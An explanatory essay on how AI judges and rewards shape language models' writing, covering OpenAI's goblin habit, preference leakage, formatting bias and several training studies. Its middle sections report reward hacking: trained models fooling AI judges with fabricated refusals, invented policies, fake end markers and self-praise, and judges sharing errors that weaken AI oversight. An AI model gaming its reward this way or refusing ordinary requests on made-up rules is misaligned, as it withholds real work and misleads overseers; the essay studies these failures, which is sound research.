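Zhao and colleagues tested a way to keep such a habit from spreading during training. While fine-tuning a model on goblin answers under one prompt, they added a penalty for changing its answers under the default prompt. Goblin mentions under other prompts fell from 39.4% to 4.5% in Qwen and from 50.5% to 6.1% in Llama, while mentions under the training prompt rose slightly. In principle, this would let a developer keep a playful personality without changing the model's other personalities. The penalty would not have removed goblin mentions inherited from earlier training, because it preserves the starting model's existing habits.

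It is unclear whether OpenAI's repairs worked, because the company does not appear to have published a count of creature words for any model after GPT-5.5. OpenAI's *Model guidance* for developers warns that a later model, GPT-6 Astra, tends toward detailed, formatted responses and "may use recurring phrases across sessions". It doesn't name the phrases or give a cause, so the warning isn't evidence that the goblin metaphors came back, but it does suggest that removing one set of words did not end verbal habits in general.

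The goblin metaphors were also unusually easy to notice, because goblins are rare in most human writing and readers are likely to remember seeing them repeatedly. OpenAI notes that no evaluation or training metric pointed to the problem and that the first clue came from complaints. If a reward favored a common transition or slightly longer paragraphs, that habit could carry into later models in the same way without anyone noticing, and a filter for particular words would not catch it.

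### Was there an AI judge?

OpenAI refers only to a "reward signal" and does not identify what produced it. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman's ChatGPT Couldn't Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) describes the reward as coming from human evaluators who ranked responses, but OpenAI's account doesn't support that detail. Scoring every answer in a large reinforcement learning run by hand would be impractical, so an automatic grader is more likely. It could have been a language model given a description of the Nerdy personality, or a reward model trained on human ratings. If it was a reward model, the preference for goblins may have started with the human raters. The incident shows how training on a skewed reward can affect a model's writing, but it isn't a documented case of AI feedback. To document one, researchers would need to train models against a judge they know to be an AI.

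The habit also differs from most machine style because "goblin" is, at first, a surprising word in an answer about software. A reward for playfulness strengthened it, so the same loop can evidently carry unusual features as well as predictable ones. After a model has trained on many goblin examples, however, the word becomes more predictable to the model. If that model then serves as a judge and leans toward predictable text, it might favor goblins even without a reward for playfulness.

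OpenAI did not test this. After the audit, it measured only how often models write the words, not how they score someone else's text that contains them. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* comes closest to testing the models' opinions. It asked GPT-5.5 "Goblins, good or bad?" ten times with no system prompt, and the answer was "Bad" every time. With the Codex prompt, which includes an instruction not to mention goblins, the answer was "Good" all ten times. An answer that reverses with the prompt is a poor guide to the model's opinion of goblins, and the question was not about prose. A proper test would have GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 judge the same pairs of answers, with the two answers in each pair identical except for a creature metaphor in one.

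## Models trained to please an AI judge

Outsiders rarely know what produced the reward in a commercial training run. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) at Meta Superintelligence Labs and Yale avoided this problem by building the whole chain of judges themselves. They chose a strong open model, gpt-oss-120b, as the "gold-standard" judge and used its scores to train smaller judges. They then used the smaller judges to train writing models, so every verdict in the experiment came from an AI.

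### A large judge and its smaller copies

The gold-standard judge used a 0-to-9 scale to score about 164,000 answers to a broad mix of requests, taking into account instruction-following, helpfulness, accuracy and harmlessness. Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters learned to reproduce these scores. The non-reasoning judges among them output only a number, while the reasoning judges wrote out their reasoning first. They learned to do this by imitating gpt-oss-120b's own written reasoning, followed by a round of reinforcement learning.

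Three small chat models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B) each wrote eight answers per prompt, and group relative policy optimization favored the ones that a judge scored highest. The reward was the judge's expected score, so a 60% probability of an 8 and a 40% probability of a 9 gave a reward of 8.4. Fractional rewards separate answers that would tie on a whole-number scale.

The two kinds of judge scored similarly on a fixed test. Liu and colleagues measured agreement with gpt-oss-120b on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. The 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge scored 87.8 and the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge 85.9. But the judges had very different effects when used as sources of reward.

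Most writers trained against non-reasoning judges eventually got the maximum score of 9 from the judge that trained them, but their scores from gpt-oss-120b rose at first and then fell. This is reward hacking, in which a model earns high reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. Larger judges delayed the fall, but neither they nor a penalty for moving away from the starting model prevented it. Giving the 14B judge rubrics written by gpt-oss-120b raised its agreement to 89.7, but the writers still hacked it.

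With the reasoning judges, the scores from gpt-oss-120b kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then steeply. When the researchers read the answers, they found reason to doubt that the higher scores meant reasoning had fixed the problem.

### What the writers learned to write

When prompted for at least 350 words on habits to change to succeed, the trained Llama model refused on the grounds that "platform policy" forbade it to write text. It then printed a fake marker for the end of its response, added a comment that the refusal had been correct, and made up a policy banning exactly this request. It followed the same pattern in the hundred or so answers that Liu and colleagues checked by hand.

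The gold-standard judge gave these answers high marks, even though its prompt already contained rules against such tricks. Rewriting the prompt several times didn't help. The routine also worked on a judge that had played no part in the training. On the Arena-Hard-V2 benchmark, where GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with a baseline model's, the Llama model scored 89.6% on creative writing, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%, but only 39.1% on the hard prompts. The two Qwen writers did not match the Llama model.

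Another run used a reasoning judge that compared answers in pairs, and each answer's reward was the share of the other answers in its group that it beat. The Llama model trained this way scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, about level with OpenAI's o3. Its answers contained false end-of-file markers, repeated praise for themselves, and invented requirements that they met. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these requirements as the user's own. The scores already include the benchmark's statistical correction for style, so such a correction does not protect against this kind of exploit.

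The reasoning judges' training seems to explain why the trick also worked on gpt-oss-120b. When Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges by reinforcement learning alone, with no written reasoning to imitate, the writers fooled only the judge that trained them. Yet the 4B judge trained this way agreed with gpt-oss-120b almost as well as before (85.1 against 85.9). Imitating a judge's reasoning probably copies its weaknesses so closely that a writer trained to fool the copy can also fool the original. These results also mean that a test on fixed pairs of texts, like those with product descriptions, can miss how a judge will change the writer it trains.

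The experiment is strong evidence that training against an AI judge can transform how a model writes, but it doesn't show that the result is machine style, because chatbots don't normally answer essay requests with invented policies. The main runs also had no penalty for distance from the starting model. In the formula for the best solution, this corresponds to β approaching 0, where the optimum is the highest-scoring text, however unlikely the starting model was to produce it.

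### Self-judged training on arithmetic

Reward hacking is easiest to measure where answers are right or wrong. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had Qwen3-4B write answers to GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and judge them without seeing reference answers. In each of two rounds, the model answered 128 training questions four times each, and Zhou used DPO to train it on pairs of answers, one it had accepted and one it had rejected. Zhou measured accuracy on 1,319 separate questions by checking the model's answers against the true ones, which were hidden from it throughout.

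The judge's pass rate rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while accuracy stayed at about 0.20. The pass rate breaks down as

pass rate = a·t + (1 − a)·f

where a is accuracy, t is the share of right answers that the judge accepts and f is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. With a at 0.2, wrong answers make up 80% of the total, so f has most of the influence. In one typical run it rose from 65% to 91%, enough to add about 21 points to the pass rate. The formula also limits the damage, since the pass rate can exceed accuracy by at most 1 − a.

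When Zhou replaced the judge's verdicts with the true answers and kept the rest of the method the same, accuracy rose by 3 points and the judge's inflation disappeared, so the verdicts, not DPO, had caused the inflation.

Accuracy was so low because Zhou deliberately suppressed the model's reasoning by telling it to return only a final answer and a trace in a fixed format. With normal reasoning, the model got most problems right, and the gap between pass rate and accuracy shrank to around 10 points. There was no inflation on TruthfulQA, a test of factual questions. On math problems, inflation appeared in three of five runs with Gemma-3-12B as both writer and judge.

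These results all concern correctness. Zhou found no shared change in style behind the higher pass rates. The wrong answers that the judge accepted from Qwen became shorter on average, with a clean structure and bad arithmetic, while Gemma's outputs grew longer in the three runs where the judge was fooled. The experiment therefore can't show that self-judged training produces machine style. It does show that when a judge can't or doesn't check what its developer cares about, training strengthens whatever the judge responds to instead. Because good prose has no answer key, a judge of essays is always in that position to some degree.

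Zhou's remedy, making the judge write down its own answer before using the candidate's, is hard to apply to prose. It cut the share of wrong answers the judge accepted to 1.2%, compared with 71.9% when the judge was told to recompute the answer. The judge could already solve 93% of the problems, but the candidate's answer swayed its verdict. The remedy works because the judge can check whether two numbers match. Two good essays on the same subject needn't resemble each other, and a judge that wrote its own essay first might reward similarity to its own prose. Zhou leaves open-ended writing to future work and suggests having the judge commit to a rubric instead.

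### When several judges make the same mistake

To test whether judges from different companies would catch each other's errors, Zhou gave the trained model's answers to other judges without any further training. The table shows how many wrong answers each judge accepted in the run with the smallest effect.

| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the model itself) | 65% | 91% |
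| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, all accepting | 44% | 55% |

Even the strictest rule, which rejected an answer if any of the three judges did, let through 55% of the wrong answers. The average over three runs was 65%. If the judges had erred independently at the rates in the table, the panel would have passed 24% of wrong answers before training and 47% after. The judges therefore made many of the same mistakes from the start. After training, the panel failed mainly because two of its three members accepted almost everything.

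A panel of AI judges offers less protection than its size suggests if the judges make the same errors. Suppose that half of all wrong answers look plausible, and that each of three judges accepts 90% of the plausible ones and 10% of the rest. Each judge then accepts 50% of wrong answers overall. If their errors were independent, all three would accept a given wrong answer 12.5% of the time, but they do so 36.5% of the time because the same answers tend to fool them. If training then makes every wrong answer look plausible, the figure rises to 73%.

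In Zhou's general version, s stands for how plausible an answer looks, and qᵢ(s) is the probability that judge i accepts a wrong answer with that s. If every qᵢ rises with s, then

E[q₁(s)·q₂(s)·q₃(s)] ≥ E[q₁(s)]·E[q₂(s)]·E[q₃(s)]

where E is the average over wrong answers. Majority votes and averages don't escape the problem, because under any rule where an extra "accept" never hurts an answer, the chance of acceptance still rises with s.

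Training with a reward that required all three judges on the panel to accept an answer raised the share of wrong answers that passed from 41% to 73%. The share of wrong answers accepted by Qwen3-14B, which had no part in that reward, rose from 56% to 85%.

The same mathematics applies if s measures polish or predictability instead of plausibility, provided the judges share a preference for it, as the five judges of product descriptions did for machine text. But nobody in these experiments trained a writing model against a panel of judges and measured the model's prose style.

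AI judges can also share errors about literary form. In *Capabilities and Evaluation Biases of Large Language Models in Classical Chinese Poetry* (2025), human experts and several AI judges scored 150 machine-written poems in the style of the Tang dynasty, whose verse follows strict rules of sound. The experts found serious faults of prosody in the poems by Google's Gemma, but the AI judges as a group failed to penalize them. The two groups' prosody scores for Gemma's poems had a slight negative correlation (−0.18), although the groups agreed much better on whether poems kept to their theme. Training a model on the AI judges' scores would do little to correct such faults.

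### A preference for bold text from a few hundred examples

Formatting can be tested more directly than other parts of machine style, such as prose, because a program can count it. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) paired answers containing bold text, lists or other features with copies that differed only in having the feature removed. A judge with no preference should choose each version half the time. GPT-4 Turbo chose the version with bold text in 89.5% of pairs, the one with emojis in 86.8% and the one with a list in 75.8%.

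They then looked at how much skewed data it takes to give a reward model such a preference. They started from UltraFeedback, a dataset of answers scored by GPT-4, and deleted every example with the formatting feature they were testing. They then added a small number of pairs that differed only in formatting, with the formatted answer marked as preferred.

| Added pairs, as a share of the dataset | Reward model prefers bold | Reward model prefers lists |
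|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The dataset had at most 71,600 pairs, so 0.7% is at most about 500. So few pairs can matter because the two answers in each added pair differ only in formatting. The reward model can learn to rank them correctly only by rewarding the format, and because that format was deleted from the rest of the data, no other pairs counteract this. An ordinary dataset would include some pairs where the plain answer was preferred to the formatted one, so the same 500 pairs might have less effect there. The percentages show how often the reward model prefers the formatted version, but not by how much.

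Zhang and colleagues then used the reward models to train Llama-3-8B-it, which already used a lot of bold text and lists. Llama wrote five answers to each of 59,000 prompts, a reward model picked the best and worst of each five, and DPO trained Llama on those two answers. Llama used more bold text and lists afterward, whichever reward model had picked the answers. This was true even of the baseline reward model, which had no pairs added to its training data, so the skewed data can't account for the whole increase. Perhaps answers with good content also tended to be the formatted ones. Llama used more bold text when trained with the reward model that had extra bold examples than with the baseline, and that difference is the effect of the added pairs.

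Training in rounds increased the formatting further. The researchers tested this with a version of Llama 3 that used lighter formatting and a reward model biased toward both bold text and lists. In the offline method, the starting model answered all 60,000 prompts before training began. In the iterative method, the model answered 20,000 prompts, trained on those answers, and then answered the next batch. The first round alone produced about as much formatting as the offline method did with all 60,000 prompts, and the later rounds produced much more. PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that also scores new answers as the model changes, had a similar effect.

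Fresh answers matter because a reward model can only pick from what the writer produces. If one answer in twenty has bold text, most groups of five contain none, and the bias has nothing to act on. As the writer uses more of it, more groups contain both kinds of answer, and the bias decides more of the choices. (Once nearly every answer has bold text, the choices run out again, unless the reward model also favors more of it.)

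Of these experiments, this one is the closest to the feedback loop across generations, but its reward model stayed the same from round to round. It therefore shows a constant bias pushing the writing further each time, rather than a growing bias.

Developers who notice a bias toward bold text can correct for it, as OpenAI tried to do with the goblin reward, but deleting the offending data works poorly. When Zhang and colleagues removed every pair with bold text or lists, they lost 57% of their data and got a worse reward model. A better method was to give the reward model two outputs, one trained to track the number of bold words or list items and the other trained not to. Keeping only the second output reduced the preference for bold from 89% to 50.5% and for lists from 92.5% to 53%, with little or no loss on a test of judging ability.

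The correction covers only features that researchers have chosen to count. Zhang and colleagues also tested a reward model that other researchers had corrected for several biases, but not for formatting. It preferred lists in 84% of pairs, up from 68.5% before the correction.

### High marks for literary nonsense

In the experiments so far, the researchers knew which judge had trained the writer. With commercial models, outsiders can only observe the finished product. The Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm*, an AFP report from March 2026, describes tests that led to a bold claim about GPT-5. Christoph Heilig, an academic at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, asked OpenAI's models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, to rate short texts out of 10 for literary quality.

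Heilig started with three plain sentences about a man who walks down a street in the rain and sees a surveillance camera, then altered them step by step with words from categories such as the body, film noir and technical jargon. Heilig repeated the tests many times. The most extreme versions were close to meaningless, with phrases such as "eschaton pooling in existential void beneath fluorescent hum". The models consistently rated nonsense above plainer text, even with their reasoning features switched on. AFP doesn't report the scores, so the size of the effect is unclear from its account.

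Heilig also added nonsense to arguments that the models had to evaluate, which changed their verdicts, sometimes for the better and sometimes for the worse. If the models had generally rated such language higher, their verdicts would have shifted in one direction, so they seem to have treated it as a sign of quality in literature but not reliably elsewhere.

These ratings complicate the idea that judges favor predictable text. A string of words like "eschaton" and "fluorescent hum" is presumably hard to predict, yet it scored well, but the Llama judge of short stories had given lower scores to less predictable ones. Both results can be right, since they involve different models and very different texts, but that would mean predictability is only one of several cues that judges use. Rare, abstract words could be another. Human critics often praise difficult writing that contains them, and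 a model might have learned that association without learning what makes the writing good.

Another judge seems to depend much less on vocabulary. *What is Good?* (2026) tested a DeepSeek model by stripping one quality at a time from literary prose, including passages by Virginia Woolf and George Orwell. Simplifying the vocabulary lowered the scores only slightly, while changes to structure mattered far more. Removing all the literary features together lowered the scores by 5.6 points. The model may have recognized the famous texts and rated them partly on reputation, which would make vocabulary look less important than it was. The two tests also made opposite changes, and adding fancy words to three bare sentences may raise their score a lot even if simplifying the words in a passage with structure and voice barely lowers its score.

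Heilig's ratings show what kind of writing the models score highly. A stronger hypothesis is that OpenAI optimized GPT-5's prose for AI judges, so the model learned to write text that other models rate highly and people find incoherent. Ratings of someone else's sentences can't establish how GPT-5 was trained or how it writes. The experiment by Liu and colleagues makes the hypothesis more plausible, because the models trained in it learned to produce text that was useless to readers but scored well with AI judges. However, those models learned to refuse requests, not to write purple prose. A controlled comparison of AI and human rewards would be a better test.

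Heilig warned that the effect could pass from one model version to the next, since companies increasingly use models to judge each other's output, and told AFP that his tests had found it across versions. AI feedback could explain why it persisted from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, but so could OpenAI reusing much of the same training data, or all large models picking up the association from human writing about literature. A preference that grew with each version, or that disappeared when a developer stopped using AI feedback, would be evidence of entrenchment.

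Later versions may also have recognized the test phrases. After publishing a similar experiment in August 2025, Heilig noticed GPT describing some of his phrases as a "literary experiment", and suspected that someone at OpenAI had modified the chatbot to recognize them. The models could also have picked up the phrases from online discussion of his work. Either way, testing whether a newer model has the same preference requires new nonsense phrases.

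Henry Shevlin, of the University of Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, agreed that such text can bypass a model's rational judgment, but told AFP that it wasn't clear this was "so very different for human beings". Shevlin expects language models to have blind spots because nearly all forms of intelligence do. The case for a distinctively machine preference depends on how much AI judges differ from people, and AFP mentions no human ratings of Heilig's texts. Many readers might also give an obscure sentence a 7 if asked to rate its literary quality. Shevlin still saw a practical danger where AI works with little human oversight, such as at academic journals that use language models to review submissions. An author who knew which phrases the model rated highly could add them without improving the paper.

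## Preference leakage: judges scoring models trained on related data

Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, studied a setup in which one model writes synthetic data, a second model (the student) learns to imitate it, and a judge scores the student's answers. Preference leakage is the inflation of that score when the judge is the model that wrote the data or a close relative of it.

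Li and colleagues consider three ways the model that writes the training data can be related to the judge. They can be the same model. One can derive from the other, through further training or by learning from its output. Or they can belong to the same family, such as two versions of GPT, which probably share much of their design and pretraining data. Such overlaps are common. For example, three well-known tests of chat models used GPT-4 to rank models such as Vicuna and Alpaca, which had learned from GPT models' text.

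In the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. Li and colleagues fine-tuned separate copies of two base models, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B, on each set of answers. They chose base models because finished assistants might already have been trained on another model's text. Fine-tuned models trained on answers from two different sources then answered the same test questions, and both source models judged the results. The questions came from two public benchmarks, Arena-Hard (500 difficult questions) and AlpacaEval 2.0 (805 questions).

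### The leakage score

Let W(i, j) be the win rate that judge j gives to the student of writer i. The student's average over the two judges is

A(i) = [W(i, i) + W(i, j)] / 2

and the leakage score for the pair is

L = ½ · { [W(i, i) − A(i)] / A(i) + [W(j, j) − A(j)] / A(j) }

On AlpacaEval, GPT-4o gave its own Mistral student a win rate of 55.1% against Gemini's student, while Gemini gave the GPT-4o student only 36.8%. GPT-4o's figure is 9.15 points, or 19.9%, above the two judges' average of 45.95%. Gemini's student got 63.2% from Gemini and 44.9% from GPT-4o, so Gemini's figure is 16.9% above the average of 54.05%. The mean of these two relative differences is 18.4%.

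Without ties, the formula reduces to L = d / [4A(1 − A)], where d is the change in a student's win rate when the judge changes, here 18.3 points. For evenly matched students, the denominator is 1, so L equals d. Under the Bradley–Terry model, switching judges changes the reward gap between these two students by about 0.75.

The score measures disagreement between two judges, so it can't detect a preference for machine text that all judges share. If GPT-4o and Llama both overrated GPT-4o's student by 10 points, for example, their score would be zero. Yet when judges chose between machine and human text, the shared preference was far larger than any judge's extra preference for its own model.

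### Results by judge, student and benchmark

Li and colleagues later added Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which makes six pairs.

| Writers and judges | Mistral, Arena-Hard | Mistral, AlpacaEval | Qwen, Arena-Hard | Qwen, AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 28.7% | 18.4% | 37.1% | 18.6% |
| Llama and Gemini | 13.1% | 19.8% | 25.4% | 18.4% |
| Claude and Gemini | 16.5% | 7.1% | 18.5% | 11.1% |
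| GPT-4o and Claude | 12.2% | 8.6% | 13.0% | 10.4% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −1.5% | 1.4% | 1.0% | 2.3% |
| Llama and Claude | −4.4% | −2.6% | 0.0% | 1.7% |

Every pair that includes Gemini has a clearly positive score. The score alone doesn't show which judge in a pair favors its own students, so Li and colleagues had three people compare the students' answers to 100 AlpacaEval questions. Relative to the majority human verdict, Gemini favored its own students most, followed by GPT-4o and then Llama. This may be because Gemini has the most distinctive style of the three, which would give its students more to pick up.

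Arena-Hard usually produced higher scores than AlpacaEval, perhaps because its questions are harder or of different types, but its scores are less stable. Rewording the judges' instructions raised the Mistral score for GPT-4o and Gemini on Arena-Hard from 28.7% to 38.7%, while on AlpacaEval the score fell from 18.4% to 16.5%. Differences of a few points between conditions therefore mean little. Leakage was smallest on mathematical questions and larger on writing and programming, where several answers can be good.

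Smaller student models tended to show more leakage. With GPT-4o and Gemini as the writers and judges, the average leakage score fell from 26.8% for a Llama 3 student with 1 billion parameters to 23.4% for one with 8 billion. The Qwen families followed the same trend less regularly. Li and colleagues suspect that small models mainly learn the features that recur in every answer, such as formatting, but they did not test this.

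The effect on a real leaderboard is harder to establish. AlpacaEval, which uses GPT-4 as its judge, ranked three Vicuna models an average of 1.33 places higher than LMArena did using human votes. That is a small shift in a list of 41 models, and three models are too few to show that leakage caused it.

### Copies of copies and diluted data

Li and colleagues also tested whether the judges' preference carries over through an intermediate model. Mistral models trained on GPT-4o or Gemini answers wrote new training answers, fresh copies of Mistral were trained on those, and GPT-4o and Gemini judged the newest models. The preference weakened only slightly. The average score was 19.3% when both rounds of training used the same prompts and 22.3% when they used different ones, compared with 23.6% for models trained directly on GPT-4o or Gemini answers.

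This experiment is the closest the study comes to following a sequence of model generations, but it tracks only the writing. The judges, GPT-4o and Gemini, kept the same weights throughout, and the Mistral models never judged anything. The experiment can therefore show that a writer's style persists in its students' students, but not that any model's preference for the style grew.

Leakage was weaker when the judge was a model related to the one that wrote the training data, rather than that same model. The average leakage score was 8.9% with GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro as judges, and 2.8% with the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro. Li and colleagues attribute the drop from 8.9% to 2.8% to differences in design and training data. The older models may also have judged less consistently, and random verdicts pull every win rate toward 50%, which lowers the score even if the underlying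 preference is the same.

Developers usually mix data from several sources, so Li and colleagues also replaced part of the 30,000 examples with answers written by humans or various other models. The original model's answers made up 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of the mix. Leakage rose with that share, and they found no threshold below which it disappeared. These percentages apply to fine-tuning data, which directly shapes an assistant's manner. A small share of synthetic text in an earlier and much larger stage of training could have a weaker effect.

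The method of training made a much bigger difference:

| How the student learned from GPT-4o or Gemini | Average leakage score |
|---|---|
| Imitating its answers (SFT) | 23.6% |
| Training on its choices between two answers (DPO) | 5.2% |
| Seeing four of its answers in the prompt, with no training | −2.7% |

Li and colleagues connect the low DPO figure with earlier findings that training on pairs causes less memorization. A simpler explanation is that in the DPO runs, GPT-4o and Gemini supplied only a verdict on each pair, after the student had learned to answer from human-written examples. A verdict carries one bit about a judge's taste, far less than the hundreds of words in the judge's style that a student gets from an answer it imitates. So in this experiment, synthetic data passed on much more of a model's style than AI feedback did. However, the comparison covers only one round of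 DPO, and in the experiments with bold text and lists, repeated rounds with fresh answers had a larger effect.

### What the judges react to

Li and colleagues asked each judge whether a given answer came from a model trained on its data (its "student"), and which of two answers did. None of the judges could reliably tell, so recognition may not explain why a judge would favor its students. GPT-4o was right 41% of the time on single answers and 52% on pairs, Gemini 53% and 44%, and Llama 42% and 30%. Llama's score on pairs means it usually picked the other model's student.

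Yet the students' answers were easy to tell apart. BERT, a small older language model that Li and colleagues trained for the task, correctly identified which of three students had written an answer 82.4% of the time. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a classifier could distinguish the responses of two copies of Qwen2.5-7B trained on different sets of synthetic answers with 98.9% accuracy. The inherited traits go beyond favorite words, since *Who Taught You That?* (2025) found that students keep characteristic sequences of parts of speech from the model that taught them. Judges can evidently respond to such traits without being able to identify the model they came from.

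Li and colleagues tested which features matter by having another model, Qwen3-8B, rewrite the students' answers before the judges scored them. Each rewrite was meant to neutralize one kind of feature without changing the content.

| Version judged | GPT-4o and Gemini | Llama and Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 17.5% | 18.8% |
| Style neutralized | 9.0% | 14.6% |
| Format neutralized | 9.8% | 14.5% |
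| Wording neutralized | 11.2% | 18.2% |

Style here includes tone and sentence rhythm. Neutralizing it almost halved the score for GPT-4o and Gemini, but the other rewrites lowered it nearly as much. All the rewrites replaced some of the students' prose with Qwen's, so part of the drop may come from having any third model rewrite both answers. The results for Llama and Gemini are more informative because changing the wording had almost no effect, which means rewriting alone doesn't always reduce leakage. The drops of about 4 points each for style and format therefore probably reflect those features. Even so, most of the score for Llama and Gemini remained in every version.

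Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, found something similar for models judging their own answers. They compared the win rate a judge gave its own answers with the win rate a panel of other strong models gave those answers. For the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, the judge's rate was 18.7 points higher than the panel's, and this gap fell to 7.2 points after DeepSeek-V3 rewrote all the answers in the same "attractive" style.

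### Could the student have learned real quality?

A student that writes better answers can't get a high leakage score just by doing so, because both judges see the same answers and should reward the improvement. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, show how misleading a measure without this safeguard can be. They had models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi families judge answers from all four families, but no model judged its own. When they compared each judge's support for its own family with its support for the others, Qwen looked heavily biased (16 points) and Yi unbiased (−0.4), but most of that difference came from the quality of the answers. When they instead compared different judges' support for the same family's answers, Qwen and Yi each gave their own family 7.6 points more than the other judges did, and the average for the four families was 6.7 points.

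A subtler objection is that each writer has its own standard for a good answer, which its student learns and unrelated judges miss. If people can see that kind of quality, controlling for their verdicts should shrink the family effect. Awuni and colleagues tested this with 248 pairs of answers on which two human raters agreed without knowing who wrote them. Controlling for the human verdict barely changed the family effect, from 0.370 to 0.382 in log-odds. The raters agreed on only about two-thirds of the pairs they saw, so their verdicts are a noisy measure of quality, and the test can't rule out merits that people overlook.

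Predictability explained more of the family effect. Text from a judge's own family had a surprise score of 0.69, compared with 1.38 for other text, so its tokens were typically about twice as probable. Controlling for this difference reduced the family effect by 61%. Awuni and colleagues don't treat the reduction as proof of cause, since a shared source could both make text more predictable and lead the judge to rate it higher. They propose varying predictability while holding quality fixed.

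On questions with known answers, the objection is partly right. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found that strong models often prefer their own answers because those answers are correct, although some also favor their own mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that nine judges gave higher scores to models whose errors resembled their own, even after controlling for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers by its small relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those by Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama was 10 points more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the mechanism, in which a judge marks a wrong answer as right when it would have made the same mistake.

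Some uncertainty about the quality of essays will remain. But rewriting the style and format reduced leakage, which unnoticed differences in the quality of the content can't easily explain. And if the style a judge rates highly is simply its own, its scores push a student model toward that style whether or not we call it quality.

### One model as both writer and source of reward

Leakage distorts leaderboard rankings, and it also distorts the reward when a judge's scores are used to train a model. *Olmo 3* describes a pipeline where this could happen. For the reasoning version of the model, Qwen3 32B wrote the preferred answers in the DPO data. In the reinforcement learning that followed, Qwen3 32B was also the default judge for general chat prompts, which made up about a fifth of all prompts, scoring each answer from 0 to 1.

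Leakage would act differently there than on a leaderboard, because only differences within a group of answers count, so a bonus that every answer receives for its inherited style cancels out. Suppose seven of eight equally good answers have the judge's style and score 0.80, and a plainer one scores 0.70. The average is 0.7875, so each of the seven gets +0.0125 and the plain one gets −0.0875, which means the reward mostly penalizes departing from the style. A student that starts out with its judge's style would therefore tend to keep it, and would move further toward it only if some answers had more of the style than others. The Olmo developers also left out the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, so little else would hold the style in place or limit its growth.

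Other parts of the recipe probably weaken the effect. The rejected answers in the DPO data came from Qwen3 0.6B, a much smaller model in the same family. Any habit that the two Qwen models share appears on both sides of a pair, so the pair gives DPO no signal to strengthen it. The ordinary chat examples for supervised fine-tuning came from DeepSeek R1, another company's model, but much of the data for mathematics, code and precise instructions came from QwQ-32B, which Qwen's developers made. Olmo's developers don't report a leakage score for it, and a controlled test would need a second run with an unrelated judge.

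## Two open model families followed as writers and as judges

The fourth link in the loop is whether training on AI data changes what models prefer when they judge. It is the hardest to test because it requires earlier and later versions of the same model. Nik Khah and Bahreini ran the most direct test so far, in September 2026. They used two open families of models with about 7 billion parameters, whose developers had released a version after each stage of training. Every version wrote short stories and judged pairs of stories. OLMo-2 has four versions: the base model and those released after SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. Zephyr has three: the base model (Mistral-7B) and those released after SFT and DPO.

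### How much of the training data came from AI

AI supplied almost all of Zephyr's post-training data, and the method needed no human annotation. In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) first trained Mistral-7B to imitate about 200,000 conversations generated by GPT-3.5 Turbo. For DPO, they used 64,000 prompts with four model-written answers each. GPT-4 rated the answers, and the highest-rated answer to each prompt became the preferred one in its training pair.

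OLMo-2's data is more mixed. According to *2 OLMo 2 Furious*, its SFT set has about 939,000 examples and follows the recipe in *Tulu 3* (2024). The Tülu developers kept existing answers by people or by leading models, and had GPT-4o write most of the missing ones. Counting by source, models wrote the answers in roughly three-quarters of the examples. About half the examples are mathematics or code, which probably teach less about prose than Zephyr's conversations. For DPO, 20 models answered about 367,000 prompts, and GPT-4o rated the answers. The last stage rewarded only what a program can check, such as the solution to a math problem.

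Both families therefore went through one generation of training on synthetic data and AI feedback. But neither has a control version trained on human answers and human ratings, so a change between stages could come from post-training in general rather than from AI data. OLMo-2's base model had also already been trained on synthetic text, since about a fifth of its midtraining mix was mathematical text, most of it synthetic.

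### The writers became more predictable

Each copy wrote 20 stories for each of ten prompts, such as "Write a very short story about the last phone call ever made", with a limit of 220 tokens. Nik Khah and Bahreini measured predictability with the surprise score, which is lower for more predictable text. At first they scored each story on its own, which raised the scores of short stories because the opening tokens of any text are hard to predict. One OLMo-2 story consisting of the word "Silence" scored 6.2. They fixed this by putting the writing prompt before the story and averaging over only the story's tokens.

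For an outside view of each story, they computed the score under the other family's base model. To measure familiarity within the family, they computed the score under the family's fully trained model and subtracted the score under its base model. A negative difference means that training made the story easier for the family's model to predict.

| Writer | Surprise score for the outside reader | Familiarity within the family |
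|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 base | 1.915 | +0.434 |
| OLMo-2 SFT | 9.2% lower | −0.121 |
| OLMo-2 DPO | 7.0% lower | −0.567 |
| OLMo-2 final | 7.7% lower | −0.581 |
| Zephyr base | 2.105 | +0.243 |
| Zephyr SFT | 24.9% lower | −0.139 |
| Zephyr DPO | 24.0% lower | −0.325 |

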